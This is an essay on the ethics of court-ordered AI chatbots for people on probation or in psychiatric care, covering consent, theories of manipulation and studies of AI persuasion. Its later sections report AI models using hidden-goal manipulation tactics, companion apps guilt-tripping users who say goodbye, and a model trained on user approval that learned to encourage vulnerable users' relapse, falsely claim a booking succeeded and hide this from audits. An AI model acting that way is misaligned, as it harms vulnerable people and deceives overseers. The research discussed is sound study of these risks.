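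Burns and colleagues (2013) ran a randomized trial of community treatment orders in England with about 330 patients who had psychosis. Over the next year, 36% of patients on an order returned to the hospital, as did 36% of those on a much shorter period of supervised leave. Both groups spent some time under compulsion, so the trial only shows that a long period did not measurably reduce readmissions compared with a short one. The result still weakens the case for adding a compulsory chatbot on the theory that more control must help.

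### Research on people who can't easily refuse

Federal rules give prisoners in the United States special protection in government-funded research, because it is hard to refuse in prison. The ethics board reviewing a study must include a prisoner or someone who can represent prisoners. The benefits of taking part can't be so attractive, compared with ordinary prison life, that they impair a prisoner's ability to weigh the risks. Parole boards must not take participation into account, and researchers must tell prisoners this in advance.

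These rules generally don't cover people on probation or parole who live at home. The federal Office for Human Research Protections counts people detained in a treatment center as a condition of parole as prisoners, but not people supervised in the community. A woman using an app at home therefore lacks the special protections given to a woman in a locked treatment center, though both could go to jail for leaving the program.

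Ethics boards must still protect anyone vulnerable to coercion, but they choose which safeguards to add. A board could easily borrow the parole rule and require researchers not to tell probation officers who declined to take part. That requirement would be harder to apply in a study like the one in Shanghai, because the social workers who supervised participants also used the system.

If a participant goes to jail during a study, the rules for research on prisoners apply, and the researchers need another review before they continue with that person. Researchers who study probation should plan for this from the start, since some of their participants will almost certainly be jailed.

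These research protections don't apply when an agency simply buys an app and requires people to use it. Someone in a trial of the app may therefore have more right to refuse than someone later required to use the finished product.

### Does the agreement cover the next version?

The woman can consent only for herself. If she shares a tablet with her sister, who signed nothing, the app or a search of the device could expose the sister's messages too. *The Surveillance of System Adjacent Individuals* (2026) argues that supervision conditions already let the government search the homes and shared devices of people who have not been charged with a crime.

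It is also unclear how long the woman's own consent lasts. Someone who agreed to use PARCA in 2022 would have agreed to an app without the AI analysis that Q2i now advertises. That consent can't reasonably cover the analysis, because the app now does different things with the person's information.

Changes to the underlying language model are harder to assess, because the app may look the same afterward. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model too flattering. A patient who had agreed to talk to a supportive chatbot would not have agreed to one that praised his worst ideas, but he might not have noticed the change.

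A patient can consent to therapy without approving every sentence in advance. That consent still holds if the therapist takes a course and starts using new techniques, but it normally wouldn't if the clinic replaced the therapist without saying so, or if the therapist began sending notes to the police. Most updates to a companion's model are probably like the new techniques, but some are more like a new therapist, and the vendor may not know which until it has tested the new version.

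A good consent agreement would set limits that hold for every version of the chatbot: who can read the conversations, what the chatbot will report and how it may try to influence the user. The vendor would test each update against those limits, and the agency would ask for consent again only if it wanted to change one. Asking after every update would not help much, because people would soon tap "agree" without reading, and if refusing meant jail, they would face the same threat each time.

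The person also needs a safe way to refuse the change. If the woman who took the app instead of 60 days in jail rejects a new version of the chatbot, she should be able to keep the location tracking and see an officer instead of using the chatbot. Otherwise the agency could change the deal whenever it liked, and she would have to accept each change or serve the 60 days.

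## What separates support from manipulation?

A consent agreement that limits how a chatbot may influence people has to specify which kinds of influence are acceptable. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning instead of engaging it. A program can involve manipulation without coercion, or the reverse.

Suppose a court orders a man to complete 12 online lessons about drinking. The app tells him that the judge requires them, that his officer will see whether he finishes, and that he could go to jail if he doesn't. He has very little choice, but nobody is misleading him. Another man chooses to download a recovery app, and a friendly character in it tells him that people who skip the paid daily sessions nearly always relapse. The company made that claim up, so it is manipulating him, even though he can delete the app whenever he likes.

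Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Online Manipulation* (2019) calls coercion "blunt and forthright." A coerced person usually knows what is happening and can explain afterward why he gave in, while a manipulated person may not be able to. A man under a court order can ask a lawyer to challenge it, but a man whose recovery app manipulates him may not know he has anything to complain about. This openness doesn't make coercion less serious than manipulation, since imprisonment is also done openly.

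### What makes an influence manipulative?

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026) sorts most theories into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

If bypassing reason means avoiding a person's deliberation altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, a chatbot hardly ever does it, because a man on probation has to read and understand a message before it can affect him. But if it means any influence that isn't rational, then putting a frightening picture on a cigarette pack or wearing a suit to a job interview is manipulation. The philosopher Massimo Renzo offers a better account, in which the manipulator uses a person's reasoning but interferes with his efforts to respond to the reasons he has. It is still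 unclear which reasons count. A chatbot might get a man to an appointment by playing down the shift he will miss, which helps him stay out of jail but may make him lose his job.

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, gave an influential version of the trickery theory, in which a manipulator tries to make someone fall short of three ideals: beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the decision, and emotions should fit the situation. If a chatbot tells a man who has missed one check-in that he has let everybody down, the message is manipulative even though he did miss it, because the guilt it produces is out of proportion.

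Nagging is harder for this theory to explain. A chatbot that asks a man 11 times in one evening to do his exercises may not give him a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. In *The Mistake Account of Manipulation*, Noggle (2026) now treats manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, and one such mistake is giving in against your own better judgment. That covers some people who give in to nagging, but not a man who sensibly decides that ten minutes of exercises is the easiest way to get some peace.

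Susser and colleagues describe manipulation as hidden influence that typically exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions. In their example, you love martinis and intend to spend the evening drinking, though you accept that you shouldn't. If your friends secretly plan to post articles about the calories in alcohol where you will see them, they manipulate you, even though you agree with their aim. By the same reasoning, a recovery chatbot can manipulate people toward a goal they accept.

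A chatbot doesn't have to explain the psychology behind every sentence. Susser and colleagues point out that people can do without explanations when they can make reliable assumptions, such as that a health warning is meant to protect their health. The man on probation probably assumes that the chatbot asks about his week to help him. If the department has instructed the chatbot to draw out admissions for his officer, that assumption is wrong and the influence is hidden.

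The obvious objection is that guilt trips and nagging seem manipulative even when everyone can see them. Susser and colleagues reply that a person who can't resist an open guilt trip has been coerced, while one who could resist but doesn't has acted on bad reasons, and the choice is still his. This reply is least convincing for software that never gets tired. A man may see what the chatbot is doing and still give in at midnight, and the people who designed it to wear him down deserve some of the blame.

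Theories of pressure handle this case better. In a 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced, but takes it to stay on good terms. Faden, Beauchamp and King count this as manipulation because the pressure is awkward to resist but falls short of coercion. However, if all such pressure is manipulation, then so is a father's honest remark that he'd be disappointed if his son started using drugs again, even though the son may have good reason to care about his father's disappointment.

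None of these definitions covers every case. Another philosopher, Anne Barnhill, suggests that in practice, agreeing on a definition matters less than finding the feature of an influence that prompts the charge of manipulation and asking whether that feature is a problem. Four questions cover most of the features above: is the aim disclosed, is the content true, does the influence engage the person's reasons, and does it serve goals he would endorse?

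### Four ways to get a man to a drug test

Suppose the man on probation has a drug test at 10 on Tuesday, and his department has set up the chatbot to get him there. The chatbot could send any of these messages.

| Message | Is the aim disclosed? | Is the content true? | Does it engage his reasons? | Does it serve goals he would endorse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) "Your test is at 10 on Tuesday. If you miss it, your officer will report it." | Yes | Yes, if the officer will | Yes | Probably, if he wants to stay out of jail |
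| (b) "You'll earn 50 points for attending." | Yes | Yes, if the points arrive | Yes, by adding a reason | Probably |
| (c) "I'd be so sad if you failed." | Partly | No | Barely | Perhaps |
| (d) "I shouldn't tell you this, but I think your officer suspects you." | No | No | Only through a false belief | Perhaps |

The pressure in the first message comes from the conditions of his probation, which the message only reports. The message could still mislead him through what it emphasizes. If his department usually responds to a first missed test with a phone call, a message that mentioned only jail might be true but give him a false impression.

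The points are an open incentive, which Susser and colleagues count as persuasion as long as the person can turn it down.

The message about sadness is worse. There is no good reason to think it reports a feeling. If the man believes it, he has a false belief about the chatbot. Even if he doesn't, it may make him feel guilty, though his failing wouldn't hurt anyone in the way the message describes.

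The false hint about the officer is the clearest case of manipulation, yet the man may reason well from it, since turning up would be sensible if his officer suspected him. A theory that requires manipulation to bypass reasoning altogether would therefore miss this case. Even if the hint gets him to a test he wants to attend, he has still been tricked. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, call this process harm, as distinct from harm in the outcome. The hint could also lead to a bad outcome, because a man who thinks his officer has already made up their mind might skip the test, or stop confiding in someone who in fact trusts him.

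Whether the influence is honest depends on disclosure, truth and engagement with his reasons, and a good goal can't make up for a lie. Honest influence is support if the goal is his own. If he has no wish to stop using drugs and thinks the tests are pointless, the first message is still honest, but it is enforcement because the goal is the department's.

Software can produce manipulative messages without anyone intending it. A vendor's software might test hundreds of wordings and keep those that raise attendance, and it could easily settle on the message about sadness. Some philosophers hold that manipulation requires an intention, so software could manipulate people only in a loose sense. Michael Klenk instead defines it partly by negligence, as influencing someone without caring whether the method reveals reasons to them. Klenk's view is more useful here because it holds the vendor responsible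 for rewarding the software for higher attendance without checking how it achieved this.

### Is motivational interviewing manipulative?

In motivational interviewing, the counselor decides which reasons for changing to dwell on, though the method looks like the opposite of manipulation because the person voices those reasons himself. Practitioners draw out and reinforce statements in favor of change, which they call "change talk," and try not to evoke statements in favor of staying the same, which they call "sustain talk."

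William Miller, who developed motivational interviewing, addressed the charge that it is manipulative early on. In *Motivational Interviewing*, Miller (1994) explains that the charge could mean that the method changes behavior effectively, that it does so in people who haven't asked to change, or that it may work through processes they don't notice. Effectiveness is hardly an objection. But many people whom a court sends to treatment haven't asked to change, and some won't notice that they are being influenced.

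Black and Forsberg (2020) argue in *Ethical challenges in the Applications of Motivational Interviewing in HIV Care* that drawing out a person's reasons on one side of a decision may play down good reasons on the other, so the person decides without having thought it through. In *Understanding Motivational Interviewing*, Miller sees no conflict with autonomy because the counselor elicits the person's own motives and ideas. This only partly answers the concern, since a misleading summary can consist entirely of things the person said.

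A man might tell a chatbot that he'd like to stop drinking, but that he can't sleep without a drink and the treatment group meets during his shift. A selective summary might repeat only that he'd like to stop. A fuller one would also include his trouble sleeping and the schedule conflict, and he might then get help with both. If he is under supervision, he may also learn what program staff want to hear and stop mentioning these problems, and the chatbot would count his silence as progress.

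A language model's instructions can spell out its steering in a way that is rare for human counselors. The prompt in *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026) tells the model to summarize selectively so as to highlight change talk, but to "not sound insincere by ignoring sustain talk." *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026) describes a prompt for MIBot, a chatbot that counsels smokers. That prompt lists a reduction in sustain talk among the things to look for, but it also tells the chatbot to ask the smoker's permission before moving on to planning. An agency could show people its chatbot's instructions, or at least have the chatbot explain that it will concentrate on reasons for change and invite them to add reasons against.

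Defenders of the method also point to its "spirit," which includes compassion and respect for autonomy. Black and Forsberg reply that a compassionate counselor can still be wrong about what is good for someone. An oncologist might sincerely steer a patient toward another round of chemotherapy when the patient has good reasons to stop. Miller and his collaborator Stephen Rollnick do rule out some uses, such as selling products, filling private treatment beds and recruiting people for research. By the same reasoning, a vendor shouldn't use the method to keep people on a paid app or to get them to share their journals with an officer.

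Black and Forsberg accept some risk of manipulation where the method has a clear benefit, as with HIV medication, and they point out that the alternatives may be worse. An officer who lectures a client, for example, isn't obviously more respectful. For conversations about dying, Black and Helgason consider it ethically preferable, other things equal, not to steer toward a particular outcome. Steering may be easier to justify in addiction treatment if the method depends on it to work. But MAPIT, a computer program that repeated probationers' answers back to them when the answers favored change, had no effect on drug use, so there was less benefit to justify the risk.

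### Rewards, timing and affection

Contingency management does well on the four questions if people know what they can earn and how. A man can weigh a $20 voucher against a weekend of drug use. Prize draws are a less clear case. In *Protecting Minds* (2026), the philosopher Thomas Douglas defends a right against influences that change our minds through processes insensitive to reasons. He thinks some forms of conditioning can infringe this right, such as loot boxes, which are video game packages whose contents players discover only on opening them. A treatment program that lets people draw for prizes may rely on a similar excitement, though people can also decide that a chance of winning is worth having. The argument is weaker for milder forms of conditioning, since ruling out every reward that builds a habit would also rule out a badge for a month of kept appointments.

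Messages timed to moments of craving can help a person or exploit him. A man who gets paid on Fridays might ask the app to text him at six that evening with his reasons for not using. The message arrives when he is vulnerable, but he chose it beforehand. The software would be exploiting him if it used a pattern in his behavior, that he agrees to almost anything during a craving, to time a request for access to his location. Keese and Leiser (2025), in *Online Manipulation as a Potential Interference*, propose asking whether an influence is concealed, whether it targets a vulnerability, how significant the affected thoughts are, and how often and how long it continues. A message timed to a craving targets a vulnerability by design, so the case for it depends largely on what it asks of him and whether he knows about the timing.

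Simulated affection has defenders too. Users usually know that they are talking to software, and a lonely patient may get real comfort from it. People also often charm and reassure each other in ways that aren't strictly rational, and the philosopher Sarah Buss argues that much of this is benign. A chatbot with no warmth might be useless, because few people would keep talking to it.

Affection implies commitments. If a nurse tells a patient that she cares about him, he can reasonably expect her to notice when he is worse and perhaps to speak up for him. *The Ethics of Humanlikeness in AI Therapy Chatbots*, a commentary in the *Hastings Center Report*, describes an "ethical gap" in which AI therapy chatbots simulate therapeutic conversations and even relationships but can't meet the ethical requirements that go with them. It recommends standards for how humanlike the chatbots should be, and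 recommends that companies not promote them as capable of therapeutic relationships until there is more evidence about long-term effects.

It seems reasonable to let a companion be pleasant but not to let it use affection to influence the person under supervision. "Good to hear from you" makes conversation easier, while a message like "I'd miss you if you stopped" makes it harder for the person to stop using the app. If the app reports to an officer, the second message also encourages the person to confide things that won't stay private.

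### A right to mental liberty

People who object to this kind of software sometimes appeal to a right to mental liberty, which protects against certain kinds of mental interference. Mental interference means intentionally altering someone else's mental states without their consent. In *Persuasive Technologies and the Right to Mental Liberty*, Ligthart, Meynen and Douglas ask whether this right applies to the rehabilitation of offenders. They define persuasive technologies as apps and similar tools that aim to change attitudes or behavior without coercion, deception or extreme manipulation. A court can still force someone to use such a tool.

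No European treaty names this right. The European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of thought. This protection is absolute for a person's inner thoughts, but it is unclear whether it covers all thoughts or only weighty ones, such as religious and political convictions. The convention also protects psychological integrity as part of private life, though states may interfere with it for a good enough reason. Ligthart and colleagues think courts could develop these rights rather than create a new one.

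One proposal for deciding whether a technology infringes mental liberty is to consider how significant the change in someone's mind is, what the people behind it intend, and what means they use. Its proponents expect the means to be the hardest to judge. Perhaps an acceptable influence must engage reason, but it is hard to tell whether a message does so if the sender times it for when the user is most open to persuasion. Perhaps it must be resistible, but it is unclear how many prompts someone can resist over a year. Or perhaps it need only work through what a person sees and hears, unlike a drug. That test is easy to apply, but it would also permit hypnosis and indoctrination.

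Ligthart and colleagues then compare two parole conditions for a man convicted of sexual assault: attending a treatment program that aims to change how he thinks about sexual relationships, or using an app with the same aim and success rate. They ask whether the app is acceptable if the program is, and leave the question open. The app follows him into the bedroom and bathroom, where no tutor would go, and it never gets tired or embarrassed, so it can keep trying until he gives in. But both the program and the app engage his reasoning to some extent, and he might be able to ignore the app by installing it on an old phone.

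The comparison is partly out of date because it describes persuasive technologies as poor at two-way communication, whereas a language model can answer questions and respond when a user says he is uncomfortable. That could make an app more like a good tutor, but it could also help the app find the argument that wears him down. Limiting hours and the number of messages would address the worry about persistence more directly than a better model would.

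The main weakness of their argument is that it identifies the relevant considerations but doesn't settle how much each one counts, so a judge could accept all of it and still not know whether to allow the app. Aas, in *In defence of mental integrity*, responds to two objections to the right itself from Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and Peter Ubel. They object that more familiar rights already provide the same protection, and that the right would demand too much because we influence each other's minds all the time. The first objection seems right about the false hint, since a rule against lying is enough to condemn it, but it is less convincing about an app that tells no lies and never leaves a person alone.

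### May the state try to change offenders' attitudes?

The opposing view is that the state already does this. Courts send people to programs for addiction and sexual offending, and one purpose of prison is to make people reflect. Few people think this violates freedom of thought, and Ligthart and colleagues suggest possible reasons. People who commit serious crimes may have forfeited part of their mental liberty, or preventing crime may be important enough to justify infringing it. Anyone who objects to the app must therefore either show how it differs from these programs or object to some of them too.

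A victim of domestic violence has an obvious interest in whether the man who attacked her still thinks he was entitled to do it. Her interest is a strong argument against the claim that the state may never try to change anyone's mind.

Forfeiture is the weakest part of the argument. It doesn't apply to psychiatric patients who have committed no crime, or to people awaiting trial, and it is hard to see how someone on probation for a minor drug offense could have forfeited much. A legitimate aim also doesn't justify every method. A court may send a man to an anger management course, but that doesn't entitle the teacher to lie to him. In an honest course he can listen to the arguments, obey the law and remain unconvinced. He loses some of that freedom if his release depends on expressing the right attitudes, whether to a teacher or a chatbot.

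### Manipulation for someone's own good

Some manipulation might support a choice that a person has already made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. If a friend manipulates her into staying away, that seems to protect her autonomy more than undermine it. A parallel case in addiction would be a chatbot that tricks a man into keeping to a decision he made two months earlier to stop using drugs.

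Renzo replies that the manipulator still imposes an end on her, achieving her goal, instead of leaving her free to decide whether and how to pursue it. This explains why an honest method would have been better, but it is less persuasive when honest methods have failed and her life is in danger. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) adds a more practical objection, that outsiders are likely to lack critical information that the person has. A chatbot may mistake a man's visit to an old friend for the start of a relapse because it doesn't know that the friend has been sober for years.

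The paternalist's case is most convincing in an emergency. Suppose the man has gone months without drugs and writes that he is alone and about to take his old dose, which could now kill him. It would be hard to condemn a false message that his sister was on her way if it kept him from taking the dose until an ambulance arrived.

But most supervision consists of months of ordinary appointments. If a chatbot lies to get people to attend them, some will find out, and they may then disbelieve it when it warns them about a dangerous batch of drugs. The institution also has its own reasons for wanting good attendance, so it may too easily conclude that what it wants is what the man would want on a better day.

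The chatbot can usually find out whether the man wants emotional appeals by asking him. In January, it could ask whether he would like to see a photo of his daughter whenever he writes that he wants to use drugs. If he agrees, it can appeal to his feelings in March without hiding anything, and he can change his mind when he is calm. If he refuses, he may not want that kind of help, or he may not trust the people who can read his messages.

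## How strongly can current AI models change what people believe and do?

A chatbot that gives the man on probation a false hint about his officer wrongs him even if he ignores it, but how much the hint could change his life depends on whether he believes it and acts on it. Researchers have measured how chatbots influence what people believe and do in studies covering tens of thousands of people. One conversation can shift opinions a good deal and get people to sign a petition or give money. Most of the effect on opinions fades within months, and there is much less evidence about whether chatbots can change stubborn habits.

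### Nine experiments at Google DeepMind

The most useful study for this question is by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who tested the model Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They ran three experiments in each country, one each on public policy, finance and health.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, they rated their support for measures such as letting police use live facial recognition in public. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation, one stronger but riskier than the other.

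The researchers then randomly split them into three groups. One group chatted with a model that had a hidden goal, such as turning them against the policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. The second group's model had the hidden goal without the tactics, and instructions not to make up information or deceive anyone. The third group had no chatbot and turned over cards with short arguments or reviews that also favored one side.

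Afterward, everyone gave their view again and faced two tests of commitment. In the first, they could take a free step, such as signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser. In the second, they could spend part of their bonus on donating to a campaign group, investing in their chosen funds or trying the supplement. Participants learned at the end that the groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

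The table shows how many people switched sides, among those who at first opposed what the chatbot or cards argued for. It also shows how many of all participants put up money. The percentages come from the study's published counts.

| Outcome | Told to manipulate | Hidden goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: switched sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
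| Finance: invested the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: switched sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The chatbots had their largest effects in finance, where both roughly tripled the odds of switching compared with the cards. They also changed more people's minds about policy than the cards did, and more people signed the petition, but the difference in donations was not statistically significant.

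These figures combine every kind of persuasion, from good arguments to scare tactics, so the study can't show how many people the model manipulated.

### The weak results on health

Health is the domain closest to addiction treatment and psychiatric care, and the chatbots did worst there. The model with only a hidden goal was no better than the cards at getting people to switch. It was also worse at strengthening existing preferences, which grew stronger in 50% of its users, significantly fewer than the 58% of people with cards. The model told to manipulate people got more of them to switch than the cards did, but neither model significantly affected whether people paid for a trial or asked for advice.

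These results don't show that people are hard to influence about their health. Participants found the health chatbot repetitive, and those whose model had only the hidden goal rated its helpfulness 2.7 out of 5, compared with 4.3 in policy. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's built-in caution about health made it less engaging. The health cards, such as one that read "Out cold in 15 minutes!", were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users.

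A chatbot designed for a clinic would probably hold a better conversation than this one. Choosing between two invented sleeping tablets is also very different from deciding whether to take an antipsychotic, so the health result is weak evidence either way.

### More manipulation did not reliably mean more influence

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish propensity (how often a model uses manipulative tactics) from efficacy (how much people's beliefs or actions change after talking to it). To measure propensity, they had a language model search the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false urgency, and making people doubt their own perception. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model told to use them, and in 8.8% of replies from the model given only a hidden goal.

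Despite this large gap, the two models changed about the same number of people's minds on policy. Instructions to manipulate did help in some other cases, such as getting people to switch supplements, so a greater propensity to manipulate only sometimes went with greater efficacy.

People were less likely to change their views in conversations that included appeals to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change them when the model disparaged another group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. But these are only correlations, and the model may have tried guilt mainly on people who weren't changing their views, which would make guilt look less effective than it is.

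The counts of tactics are also uncertain. The language model that counted them was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but its labels matched those of human raters on only 57% of a set of difficult ones. An agency that checks its chatbot for guilt trips can learn something about whether the chatbot treats people honestly, but the agency would have to measure separately how much the chatbot influences them.

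### When the institution writes the hidden goal

The hidden-goal condition closely resembles an institution's system prompt. A line such as "Encourage the client to attend every appointment" sets a goal without telling the chatbot to manipulate anyone.

Akbulut and colleagues also ran simulated conversations in which another language model played the participant. Manipulative tactics appeared in 1.9% of replies when the model was told only to help the person decide, and in 22.3% when it had a hidden goal. The simulated users drew out more of these tactics than real people did, so the exact percentages may not apply to conversations with real people. The comparison still suggests that giving a model a goal can be enough to make it use manipulative tactics, even if nobody tells it to.

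Hidden persuasion had much less effect than open persuasion in Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot, and 3,160 registered voters used it for whatever they liked. For some of them, the researchers instructed the chatbot, in its system prompt, to argue against the user's view on universal basic income whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. After eight weeks, this had moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations. A single, openly persuasive conversation at the end moved other participants' views by 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no version of one question, the effects were about 1 and 21 percentage points.

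This is reassuring about ordinary chatbots, but less so about supervision apps, because the chatbot rarely had a chance to persuade anyone. It brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and never did so with 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade, whereas an addiction app can bring up addiction every night. Lack of opportunity doesn't fully explain the small effect, though, because even the people who heard the arguments changed their views by only about 0.07 standard deviations. The chatbot's arguments were also short, typically about 54 words.

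A smaller test by Velez and colleagues is closer to a compulsory coaching session. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that had hidden instructions either to present social media favorably or to give a balanced view. The favorable version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. The effect was modest, but it came from only one assigned topic.

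In the eight-week experiment, people with the stealth version were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. Unlike a company that wants customers, a probation department that requires the app does not have to worry about this reaction.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive?

Much of a chatbot's power to change opinions seems to come from how much it can write. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI moved people's agreement with British policy positions by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 8 for the debaters.

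The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its advantage over them disappeared. The restriction also cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

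This fits an earlier experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). According to Akbulut and colleagues, it found that the amount of factual information mattered more to persuasion than personalization or model size. A clinic could therefore reduce the pressure on patients by limiting the length of its chatbot's replies. The clinic would also need to check the replies for factual errors, since patients can't be expected to catch them.

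What gets people to act seems to differ from what changes their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), British adults talked to a model for about seven minutes and could then sign a real petition with their name and email address. The conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures.

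Of the eight strategies in the second experiment, presenting facts about the issue worked least well, raising signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan how they would act raised it by 21.2, and building up from small commitments raised it by 20.6. Combining all the strategies worked best, raising it by 23.7. Most of the effect came from people who already supported the cause.

This is fairly good news for coaching. A man who wants to stop using drugs but keeps missing his support group may need help working out which bus to take, which a chatbot can give without manipulating him. It might do much less for someone who sees no reason to stop. However, signing a petition takes a minute, and the researchers note that nobody knows whether the results would hold for harder changes, such as dieting.

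### How long do the effects last?

Hackenburg's team recontacted participants in the debating and canvassing experiments five to ten months later. The AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a related experiment, people who talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than people who had a neutral chat. That effect was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

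Other evidence suggests that a change in behavior can last. In the healthcare experiment *Directional AI Advice* (2026), patients lost access to a chatbot when their visit ended, but it still affected their medical testing at visits three to six months later. The chatbot may have changed what they asked doctors for, or they may have later used other AI tools.

Repeated contact might also sustain an effect. *Tailored to you* (2026) found that people became slightly more willing to take a chatbot's advice over successive sessions. Personalization lowered their willingness at first, so a companion that knows a lot about someone doesn't necessarily have more influence over them.

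### Companions that make it hard to leave

Experiments on political persuasion mostly test arguments. A companion can also influence people through the relationship it appears to offer, including when they try to end a conversation.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had a language model pose as a user of six popular companion apps, chat briefly and say goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to these goodbyes were emotionally manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies to 200 farewells, so a companion app can evidently operate without them.

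The researchers then tested several of these replies on 1,161 American adults. After a 15-minute chat, participants said goodbye and could leave or keep talking. Those who got a polite farewell stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.2 further messages. Those who read "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6. Those who read a plea that began "I exist solely for you, remember?" stayed for 42 seconds.

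Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger made people write more in reply to the other messages. People didn't stay because they were enjoying themselves. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing, and found that about three-quarters of the participants had said again that they wanted to leave and that many were being polite to the software.

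A minute and a half is little time to lose, and the manipulative messages also made people more inclined to quit the app. But if an officer's dashboard shows engagement, the officer could mistake a user's extra messages for commitment to recovery.

### Loneliness and dependence

*Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026) defines *dependence* on a chatbot as relying on it psychologically, using it often and feeling a need for it. Dependence doesn't necessarily involve losing control, and no official diagnosis covers it.

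The best controlled evidence comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The researchers adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. The versions most inclined to do so joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user. The researchers assigned 2,028 British adults to use different versions for five to ten minutes every weekday over four weeks.

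At first, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was only 4 points. People enjoyed the companion less over the month but became more attached to it. Their sadness at the end of conversations grew, and it grew faster with the warmer versions. Averaged over the month, the warmer versions raised this sadness by 6 points and reliance on the chatbot by about 3.

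Talking about personal and emotional subjects affected reliance more than the chatbot's warmth did. It raised reliance by almost 9 points compared with talking about politics, and the gap widened over the month. An AI coach that asks about cravings every night would be having a personal conversation even if it never claimed to have feelings.

Four weeks of using the companion did not discernibly improve participants' psychological or social health. The participants were ordinary adults, so the companion might do more for an isolated patient. But sadness rose most in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Some people are therefore likely to miss a companion if a department switches it off on the day their sentence ends.

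Other results are mixed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion every day or played word games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming. An MIT Media Lab study described by Vasiliu found that voice conversations eased loneliness at first, but the benefit faded. Heavy users were lonelier and socialized less, though this may be because lonely people use companions more.

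The same problem affects *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with others. Only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey, and the researchers didn't assign anyone to use a companion. The controlled trials are better evidence, and they suggest that attachment is a real but usually modest effect.

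### Training a model on users' approval

Training can also make a chatbot manipulative, as Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and behaved well in most of their tests. It talked to simulated users, played mostly by the same kind of model, who rated the conversations. The researchers then trained it to give more of the replies that users liked and fewer of those they disliked, and repeated the cycle.

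In one setting, users talked to a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as drugs or theft, and approved if it encouraged them to give in. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage them. In another, it learned to claim that it had booked a ticket after the booking system failed, because users gave bad ratings when it admitted the error.

The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated therapy users reward this encouragement, while the other 98% preferred sensible advice. A model can earn approval from both groups if it can tell them apart. The descriptions of the vulnerable 2% implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to use these clues, encouraging the vulnerable users and giving the others appropriate advice.

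This makes the problem hard to find. If 2% of a large caseload is vulnerable, someone who checks the conversations of 50 randomly chosen clients has about a 36% chance (0.98^50) of seeing none from the vulnerable group. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often missed the problem too. Adding safety examples during training did little to reduce the harmful behavior, and filtering out bad conversations sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

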